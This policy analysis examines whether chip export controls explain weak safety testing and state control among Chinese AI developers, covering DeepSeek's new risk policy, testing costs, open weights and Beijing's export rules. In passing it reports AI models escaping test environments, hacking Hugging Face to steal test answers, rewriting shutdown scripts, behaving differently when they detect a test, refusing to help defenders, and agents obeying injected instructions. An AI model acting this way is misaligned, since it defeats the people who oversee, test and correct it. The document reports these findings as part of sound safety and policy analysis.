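Other CAICT work focuses on content. When CAICT tested DeepSeek's R1 model with the financial company Ant Group, 6 percent of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. In a report that November, CAICT assigned medium-to-low priority to loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer reliably direct or stop, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In July 2026 the authorities began work on another benchmark, for problems such as data leaks and false answers, according to Richard Chen's (2026) *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

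Official interest in catastrophic risks grew during 2026. In February, CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new topics, and according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results. In an interview that ChinAI summarizes, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that Chinese rules for advanced AI rely mainly on researchers' ethics and quick reports to the government, and do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

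Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, fills part of the gap with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 developers around the world for risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and loss of control. The platform's early results, published in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, showed risk rising sharply in all four areas over a year. By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Such an index rises when models' abilities grow faster than their safeguards, so a higher index doesn't necessarily mean that developers are putting less effort into safety.

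Chinese safety research is also growing. Concordia AI, which published its *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* report in July, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Counts from two single months are weak evidence of a trend. They show that a shortage of chips has not stopped Chinese safety research, but because most of the research groups are at universities, they are little evidence of how companies use their own chips.

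### Companies that can buy the chips they want

xAI, the American company founded by Elon Musk, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a shortage of chips is the main reason for poor safety work. Despite having plenty of chips, it failed the summer index, whose reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. In July 2026 the company, which Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* calls SpaceXAI, was reportedly in talks to supply the US Defense Department with computing capacity worth several billion dollars. It could easily have used some of that capacity for testing.

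Mistral is weaker evidence against the cost explanation. It shows that a company can get a failing grade without facing American chip controls, but it also has far less computing power than the American leaders, so its grade could reflect the same shortage that Chinese developers complain about. The Future of Life Institute also faulted Mistral's managers for playing down the most serious risks, which they could stop doing without more chips.

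Companies in China offer a closer comparison, since they work under the same regulators. Alibaba has other businesses to pay for its compute, whereas Z.ai depends on investors. The two companies scored the same, although Alibaba should have scored well above Z.ai if money were decisive. This is some evidence against the cost explanation, but with only two companies, other differences between them could have cancelled out the effect of money.

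Comparing Moonshot with DeepSeek comes close to testing whether chip supply affects model safety. Transformer reported an American official's claim that Moonshot almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. DeepSeek's chief executive, by contrast, had complained bitterly about a lack of chips. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared DeepSeek's model with Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. With its guardrails on, DeepSeek's model was as safe as the comparable open-weight models or safer. But nobody has published how many chips each company had, and DeepSeek may also have trained on Nvidia chips.

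The richest companies have also cut back on safety promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some cited what competitors might do. These companies do not pay the self-reliance premium, so competition can weaken safety commitments without it.

The record includes actions as well as promises. Liu's *DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the business news outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. Such a delay is easier for a developer that is ahead than for one that is behind. Developers with abundant compute can still have accidents.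 In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a restricted test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test.

### What safety testing costs

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten estimates that serious testing costs about a thousandth of a training run, or $25 million for a future OpenAI model that he assumes would cost $25 billion to train. Training a model the size of Meituan's LongCat-2.0 on Huawei chips would cost roughly $29 million, so the same testing programme would cost nearly as much as the training run.

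Very little of that money would go on chips. Suppose a developer puts a model the size of LongCat-2.0 through 100,000 tests, and each one takes 100,000 tokens, enough for a long attempt to break into a computer system. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, and LongCat uses 48 billion, so the tests need about:

2 × 48 billion × 10 billion ≈ 10²¹ operations

Pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times as many as the tests. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training a model, but even if they were ten times less efficient, the tests would use only a thousandth of the chip time that pre-training did. At the rental price DeepSeek gave for Nvidia H800s, the tests would cost about $17,000. A shortage of chips is therefore a poor reason for not testing a finished model.

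Most of the cost of testing is paying people. At $100,000 each, 50 testers would cost $5 million a year, or about 3.5 percent of what Z.ai was spending on staff in 2025. A developer may find it hard to spare these people while it is adapting its models to domestic chips. Tests of biological risk may also require outside scientists, and the most informative ones measure whether a model helps volunteers do dangerous work.

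Acting on test results costs more than running the tests. If testers find a serious problem, the developer may have to repeat part of the post-training, delay the launch or run extra software that checks users' requests and the model's answers. Those checks use compute for as long as the model has customers. Gan assumed that a typical developer spends 45 percent of its compute budget on serving customers. If Z.ai had spent that share in early 2025, checks that added 5 percent to the cost of each answer would have cost it almost $9 million a year.

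Research on controlling much more capable systems could cost even more, because it can involve training many experimental models. In an extreme case, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its secured compute to this work in 2023. If Z.ai had devoted the same share of its compute budget to it in the first half of 2025, it would have spent $38 million, more than its revenue for the period.

The claim from Shanghai is therefore more plausible for guardrails and long-term research than for testing. A developer with too few chips to serve its customers has a reason to prefer a filter that uses less compute, but much less reason to skip the tests that would reveal what the filter needs to catch.

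### How DeepSeek changed in a year

DeepSeek is the best company to follow over time because outsiders examined it repeatedly. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before releasing its V3.2 model in December 2025. The following summer, it received its failing grade from the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers noted that it had no published safety framework.

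By November 2026 DeepSeek had paid Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813, the August version of its main model. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings. It found the model substantially safer than the April version. For example, the model could help people find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

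The assessment also found weaknesses that would worry a company planning to publish the model:

- When Concordia AI's testers adapted their attacks to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.
- Guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 of those points, depending on the type of risk.
- In tests of whether the model would resist being switched off, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them.

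In the shutdown tests, the model often identified the situation as a test, and it may act differently when it does not. Concordia AI published its findings more than three months after the date in the model's name, too late to inform the public before release.

On December 3, DeepSeek published a risk policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu reports that every model the company plans to publish must take tests in all four areas without the guardrails that protect its online service. DeepSeek then assigns the model to one of three levels in each area:

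- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model available. DeepSeek can publish it once it passes the relevant tests.
- **L2:** The model equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. It needs further analysis, stronger protections and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model equals or exceeds the best closed models. DeepSeek can publish it only if tests leave a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's limits.

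DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The procedure is some evidence that DeepSeek doesn't rush its releases, but the committee's members all work for DeepSeek, and nobody outside the company can force it to follow the policy.

The levels also depend on what competitors have released. If Moonshot published a model that was very good at designing pathogens, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one at the lowest level. That makes sense if the second model adds little to the danger from the first. But if several companies adopted the same rule, each new release would raise the limit for the other companies.

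DeepSeek's safety work improved in a year when it was still short of chips. According to Transformer, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in remarks leaked in July 2026 that the company needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could provide only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. DeepSeek's experience is good evidence that a company can start serious safety testing while short of chips, though DeepSeek might have started earlier or done more with a better supply.

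Any of several other changes at the same time could have led to better testing. DeepSeek's models became more capable, which gave it more to test for. China's AI regulator drew attention to loss-of-control and biological risks in a statement that Concordia AI covered in September. DeepSeek may also have had more money, since Yicai reported in November on a possible financing round of about 100 billion yuan.

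ByteDance received Nvidia H200 chips in August 2026 and had a new safety department by mid-October, but this is weak evidence that access to the chips led it to invest more in safety. The regulator's warning came between the two events, and a safety department needs managers more than chips. The evidence would be stronger if ByteDance had published how much compute the department received, or if Tencent, which got H200s at the same time, had made a similar change.

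MiniMax is a better example of caution under scarcity. Its founder described limited compute as the biggest constraint on its M4 model. Yet in December 2026 the company left some of the model's abilities out of the public version and offered them only to selected Chinese research institutions, as Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, published in the state-run Global Times. MiniMax said that in its own tests M4 had broken published encryption schemes, escaped from its test environment and attacked the company's infrastructure. A company gains some publicity from calling its model too powerful to release in full, but withholding abilities loses customers who would have paid for them.

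### Why Chinese companies publish their models

DeepSeek argues in its policy that open weights speed up research, help the economy and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Commercial reasons probably matter more for the industry as a whole. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI, so developers increasingly depend on customers abroad. Publishing a model makes it easier for foreign companies to try and lets them keep their data on their own computers instead of sending it to China.

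Scarce compute is another reason to publish a model, because a developer can gain users without having the chips to serve them. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026 because demand for Kimi K3 was straining its supply of chips. With a published model, the people Moonshot turned away could find another company to host it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that Chinese open-weight developers were concentrating on models that need little compute and that customers can adapt to many uses, which suits this strategy.

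Other companies may collect the revenue from openly released models. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone run the models commercially without paying DeepSeek. The company gets attention, corrections from outside programmers and perhaps a better chance of hiring talented people, but none of these directly provides money for chips.

Chinese companies would probably release the weights of some models even if they had plenty of chips. Meta released the weights of its Llama models while it was one of Nvidia's largest customers, and Mistral built its reputation on open weights without facing an embargo. Alibaba has kept certain models closed although chip controls apply to it too, which developers in Shanghai described as a business decision. Alibaba runs a large cloud service, so it can earn money by selling access to a closed model, which a company with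 few chips cannot easily do. This fits the idea that scarcity encourages openness, but selling access would also make business sense in a country without chip controls.

Open weights also benefit the Chinese state. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* links them to the American compute bans and argues that they expand the market for Chinese AI chips and spread Chinese technical standards to poorer countries. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that they may improve foreign users' opinion of China, and infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. A company whose government sees open weights this way has less reason to worry that releasing a capable model will get it into trouble with the authorities.

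### What happens after release

People who download a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. In Concordia AI's tests, V4 Pro broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than with them, which suggests that these changes remove much of a model's protection.

A chip shortage can therefore increase danger through open weights, even when a developer tests carefully. Whoever hosts the model, rather than its developer, pays for the chips that run it and decides whether to pay for safety filters, which a criminal has no reason to do. If the shortage leads more companies to publish their weights, more use will move away from services with guardrails.

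Several evaluations have found that Chinese models trail American ones by more in safety than in capability. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the American leaders in capability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, reported that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions. An agent that handles a company's email, for example, could follow an instruction hidden in a message and send the company's files to a stranger. Neither finding shows that a lack of chips caused the weakness. The post-training needed to teach a model to resist such instructions uses far less compute than building its general abilities.

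The size of the largest models limits who can misuse them. At one byte per parameter, M4's 2.7 trillion parameters would take up 2.7 terabytes, which would need about 20 Nvidia H200s. That is far beyond a home computer, but an organized group could rent the chips for perhaps $60 an hour, assuming $3 an hour for each. This barrier will weaken as developers learn to fit the same abilities into smaller models.

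The same openness can help defenders. Graylin and colleagues report that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a closed American model refused to help with the defence, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A filter that could tell defenders from attackers would have let the closed model help, but such filters are difficult to build because the two groups often ask for the same thing. The balance between attackers and defenders is probably worse for biological weapons, because designing a pathogen could be much quicker than producing and distributing a vaccine.

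### Whether more chips would make the models safer

The argument for loosening chip controls is strongest where safety work uses a lot of compute. With more chips, a Chinese developer could run better filters, repeat post-training after a failed test and study how its models make decisions. It could also keep more customers on its own service, with safeguards, instead of publishing weights for them to run elsewhere. A developer that is behind might also spend longer on testing if it felt less desperate.

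But a developer could use those chips for anything. Suppose DeepSeek received all 200,000 of the chips that Liang wanted and divided them in the proportions that Gan assumed. It would use 10,000 for safety research and 100,000 for making its models more capable, compared with 800 and 8,000 if it had only the 16,000 that Huawei could supply. Both amounts would grow more than twelvefold, so whether the resulting models would be safer depends on how much harder it is to protect a more capable model.

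Transformer draws the opposite conclusion from Chinese companies' poor safety practices and their habit of publishing weights. It argues that the United States should not help a careless developer build a stronger model, and therefore favours checking where exported chips end up and stopping Chinese companies from renting American chips. This argument would be less convincing if DeepSeek followed its new policy and other companies copied it. Transformer also assumes that controls would limit dangerous abilities more than they would push developers towards open weights, but nobody has measured this.

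Testing alone is little reason to loosen the controls. An overseas data centre can offer Chinese customers roughly 760 Nvidia H100s without a licence. Even at 5 percent of their peak speed, these chips could complete the 100,000 tests in the earlier example in about seven hours. Developers that blame the controls for tests they did not run should therefore have to explain which tests need more compute.

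Governments could also help Chinese developers with safety without sending them chips, for example by sharing test methods and reports of accidents. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that they would support an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. Chinese organizations such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which runs a large system for testing models, could take part. But there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release. It also develops its own models, so competitors might hesitate to let it inspect theirs.

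Graylin proposes a limited exchange in which the United States would take a few companies off its restricted lists on a trial basis, alongside tests that both countries recognize. If a company stopped cooperating, Washington could restore the restrictions, but the company would keep what it had learned in the meantime, and any model it had already published would remain in circulation.

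## State control over China's AI developers

Beijing and Washington both help decide which Chinese developers get more chips. Beijing licenses imports of Nvidia's H200, state funds own shares in some of the companies that train models, and in 2026 the government began writing rules on which models can leave the country. If the extra cost of self-reliance explained all of these measures, the state would have tightened its control mainly over developers that need its money or chips.

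### Who owns DeepSeek

DeepSeek used to rely on funding from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In June 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion. Investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). The manager of such a partnership normally makes the decisions, and the other partners share the profits. Liang also led the round, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

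In October, DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion from leading technology investors and some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The investors reportedly included Tencent, which develops its own AI models, and the battery maker CATL. In November, the question-and-answer website Zhihu said it had invested indirectly through a private equity fund, according to TechNode's *Zhihu discloses indirect investment in DeepSeek through fund* (2026).

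State institutions therefore own part of DeepSeek, but if they joined on the terms that Liang set in June, they have little formal say in running it. DeepSeek also didn't need the state to cover the extra cost of training on domestic chips. If that cost is about $12 million for a run the size of Meituan's LongCat-2.0, the money from the October round could cover it more than 1,300 times. Liang complained to investors in July that Huawei could supply only 16,000 of the 200,000 chips he wanted, so officials who influence where chips go may have more power over the company than its shareholders do.

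### Cities that compete to invest

Chen's *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026) ranks the state first among venture investors in China's technology sector. Much of the money comes from local governments. In March 2025, Reuters reported three investments within weeks in the AI developer Zhipu: more than 1 billion yuan from a group that included Hangzhou state funds, 500 million from a state-owned company in Zhuhai, and 300 million from Chengdu.

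A developer with investment offers from several cities can refuse one with unwelcome conditions. Local officials also want offices, jobs and tax revenue, so they have reason to oppose a merger that would move a company they have invested in elsewhere. Ownership by local governments can keep more developers in business than private ownership would.

State investment in China's AI developers is weak evidence that chip costs led the state to get involved. Chinese governments also invested heavily in solar panels and electric cars, although neither industry faced an embargo comparable to the one on chips. Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public in Hong Kong, so the state isn't their only source of money.

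### Rationing chips

The cost explanation is strongest for chips, because a government has little reason to ration them when they are plentiful. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had begun to intervene in how SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, distributed its scarce advanced output, giving priority to Huawei. The same month, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips. Regulators had already encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, and in August 2026 officials were approving imports of Nvidia's H200 chips case by case.

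Some of these measures create the cost of self-reliance, though they might seem to result from it. Guaranteed customers may eventually help Huawei make better and cheaper chips, but until then developers who use state-funded data centres bear much of the cost.

Rationing has not concentrated China's chips in one national laboratory. The 200,000 chips that Liang wanted equal about 4 percent of the 4.6 million accelerators that CSIS projected China would have at the end of 2025. Many of those were older or weaker chips already in use, so officials could not easily have reassigned them. But if Beijing had wanted to make DeepSeek its sole champion, it could have given the company more than 16,000 new chips by making others wait. Beijing may have given priority to Huawei's own projects or to military users, whose allocations are not public.

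### Keeping models, companies and people at home

Other state controls, such as those on overseas deals, have little to do with the price of chips. In April 2026, the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. New rules in June tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data.

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times on July 8, 2026, described meetings over the previous month between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The participants discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. One source said officials had also raised the possibility of restricting who could fund AI start-ups and treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as national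 security offences. The Straits Times has also reported that China extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private companies.

On October 16, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft was narrower than the July talks had suggested. The table combines details from AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

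| Treatment in the draft | Examples |
|---|---|
| Banned from export | Large models trained on the state's "core data"; agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure |
| Restricted | Models of any size trained on "important data"; designs for AI chips with stacked components |
| Simplified licensing | Open-source exports; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
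| Outside the controls | Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces; technology that is already public |

Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared, although the public could comment on it until November 15. On October 22, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. Their approvals took less than a week, so officials were evidently not using registration to stop every major release. A week is also too short for a thorough safety evaluation, unless the testing had begun earlier.

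The draft's exemptions have mixed effects on safety. A foreign customer who uses a model through its developer's website is still subject to the developer's filters, so it makes sense to exempt this access while requiring licenses for downloads. But the exemption for public technology leaves a published model outside the controls however dangerous it proves to be. It may also give developers a reason to publish before the rules are final.

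The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, but much of the draft protects state data and valuable technology. The data rules would not stop the release of a model trained entirely on public data, even though such a model could help someone design a pathogen.

Simpler licensing for computing centres abroad could also help companies that avoid the cost of domestic chips by using Nvidia chips there. A government determined to control developers by making them depend on Huawei would be unlikely to offer this. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the proposed restrictions as more clearly defined, which could leave officials less room for arbitrary decisions.

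### Competition and consolidation

Eight days after Reuters reported the talks on restricting advanced models, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it called the largest open-weight system yet built. Independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined tests, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). The release suggests that the state was not yet deciding which strong models could leave the country, since K3 would have been an obvious one to stop.

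Moonshot's competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent. They compete hard on price as well as model size, according to Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026). BOFIT (2026), a research institute of Finland's central bank, reported that four of the five best open-weight models in August 2026 came from China.

Low prices could drive some of these developers out of business or into mergers without any order from Beijing. Large companies are also buying stakes in smaller ones, as Alibaba did with Moonshot and Tencent with DeepSeek. Such investments can happen even where chips are plentiful, as Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic show. A chip shortage may speed them up, since a start-up that cannot buy chips has more reason to seek a partner that owns some.

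Evidence of state direction would be stronger if officials denied chips to a healthy company until it merged, or made a profitable one give its best researchers to a rival. Investment by a state fund is harder to interpret, because the fund may want a good return or may be carrying out a policy that private investors would reject. The price it paid and the rights it received would help show which.

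Chip shortages can also spread power among more organizations by encouraging developers to publish their models, which other companies can then build on without repeating the training. Stanford HAI found that a diverse group of Chinese developers was releasing open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation calls Beijing's support for such models a deliberate response to constraints. However, *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, leaves open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it out of necessity.

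### Evaluators that also build models

Responsibility for testing is spread across several organizations. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the registration of public chatbots and concentrates on their content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) runs benchmarks, and a national standards committee writes technical guidance. Universities and Concordia AI do much of the work on catastrophic risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, links several institutions and represents them abroad.

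With so many evaluators, one may notice a danger that another missed but have no power over the release. Central control of testing would help if one capable body had access to models before release and the right to delay them.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tests other developers' models and also makes its own, called Intern. This double role shows why it matters who does the testing. People who train models know how models fail, and they have the chips and skills for difficult tests, such as retraining a model to see whether its refusals disappear.

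But if the laboratory had to decide whether DeepSeek's next model was safe to publish, a strict verdict could both protect the public and delay a competitor. The laboratory would also see an unreleased model and might learn how DeepSeek had made it. If it then tested its own model, its managers would have to choose between a successful launch and reporting an embarrassing result. Quality departments in Soviet factories were in a similar position, because they answered to the directors whose output they checked.

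The laboratory's two roles create a conflict of interest, though they do not prove that its tests are biased. The government could have another institution repeat the laboratory's tests of its own models and compare the results. It could also separate test staff from model developers and forbid them to share what they learn. Concordia AI avoids this conflict because it does not sell a competing model, but it assessed DeepSeek's model because DeepSeek hired it. A strong inspector would need to be independent of developers and have the legal right to examine a model without an invitation.

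### Stopping a release and ordering one

Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one publishes. If one authority with equally good judgement decides for all five, the chance falls to 10 percent. The authority would do worse than the separate developers only if it were wrong more than 41 percent of the time.

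If the authority can only block releases, it cannot make a dangerous release more likely, even if it judges badly, as long as developers remain as careful as before. Developers might become less careful if they expect officials to catch their mistakes. The danger is greater if the authority can also order a release, because it can then overrule a developer that wants to wait.

Deployment targets could create such pressure. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent "penetration" by 2027. An official who has to meet that target has a reason to approve an agent that needs more testing, much as railway managers under Mao had reason to open unfinished lines. Most of these devices and agents, however, will be far less dangerous than a leading model.

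Central control may also reduce the pressure to race, because a ministry could forbid domestic companies from cutting their tests to launch first. But the ministry could not remove the pressure to keep up with American developers, and merging the companies into one stronger laboratory might increase it.

A government that knows what its developers are doing can also warn other countries. In September 2026, China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. A warning about a model that has escaped its developer's control would be much more useful if it came within hours. But the channel works only if someone at the company tells the government and the government is willing to tell the rival government.

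Some of the controls discussed in July could make that less likely. If leaking proprietary technology became a national security offence, a researcher might hesitate to describe a dangerous fault to anyone outside the company, because the explanation could reveal how the model works. Travel limits would also make it harder for researchers to learn about faults that foreign developers have found. Soviet secrecy kept reactor operators from hearing about accidents at other plants. An explicit exception for safety reports would reduce this danger with little downside for the state.

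### The American order to withdraw Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Straits Times reported that by July 8 the government had lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but only some trusted American organizations could use Mythos.

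The US government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. An October article in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. The leading American developers have far more chips than any Chinese developer and can buy the best ones, so the cost of self-reliance cannot explain why the US government took control of these releases.

A better explanation is that both governments feared how foreign states would use AI models that had become powerful enough to matter to national security. American officials worried that foreign intelligence services would misuse Anthropic's models, and Chinese officials worried that Washington would use Mythos to attack Chinese software. Beijing met with developers in roughly the same weeks as the American order.

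China's choice of targets also fits this explanation better than the cost explanation. Alibaba and ByteDance are among the Chinese developers least in need of state money, yet both attended the July meetings. If financial need had been the deciding factor, officials could have left them out and focused on companies with large losses. Limits on foreign investors would even raise the cost of capital for start-ups that already struggle to pay for chips.

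Comparison with the United States is less informative about chip rationing and public ownership. The US government does not need to ration domestic substitutes for Nvidia's chips, and it has not bought stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI, as Chinese state institutions have in DeepSeek. It did take a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, partly to secure domestic production. In both countries, the desire for self-reliance seems to explain state intervention in chipmaking better than it explains state control over finished models.

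American chip controls may still have encouraged Beijing to restrict exports, but by causing resentment rather than by raising costs. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, defended the October draft in Global Times partly by complaining that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology. The commerce ministry, however, said the draft did not target any country. If resentment is part of the reason for Beijing's controls, cheaper chips would not necessarily persuade it to loosen them.

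The timing is weak evidence against cost as the reason Beijing proposed stricter export rules. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August 2026, which should have eased their shortage, but Beijing proposed the rules two months later. The evidence is weak because the shipments were small compared with what the industry wanted, and officials had begun planning the rules before the chips arrived.

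A better test will come after February 17, 2027, when the grace period ends for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Developers that lose their rented Nvidia chips will need many more chips from Huawei. If officials then give those chips only to companies that accept state directors, mergers or orders about what to train, the cost of self-reliance will have centralized Chinese AI, which it had not done by December 2026.
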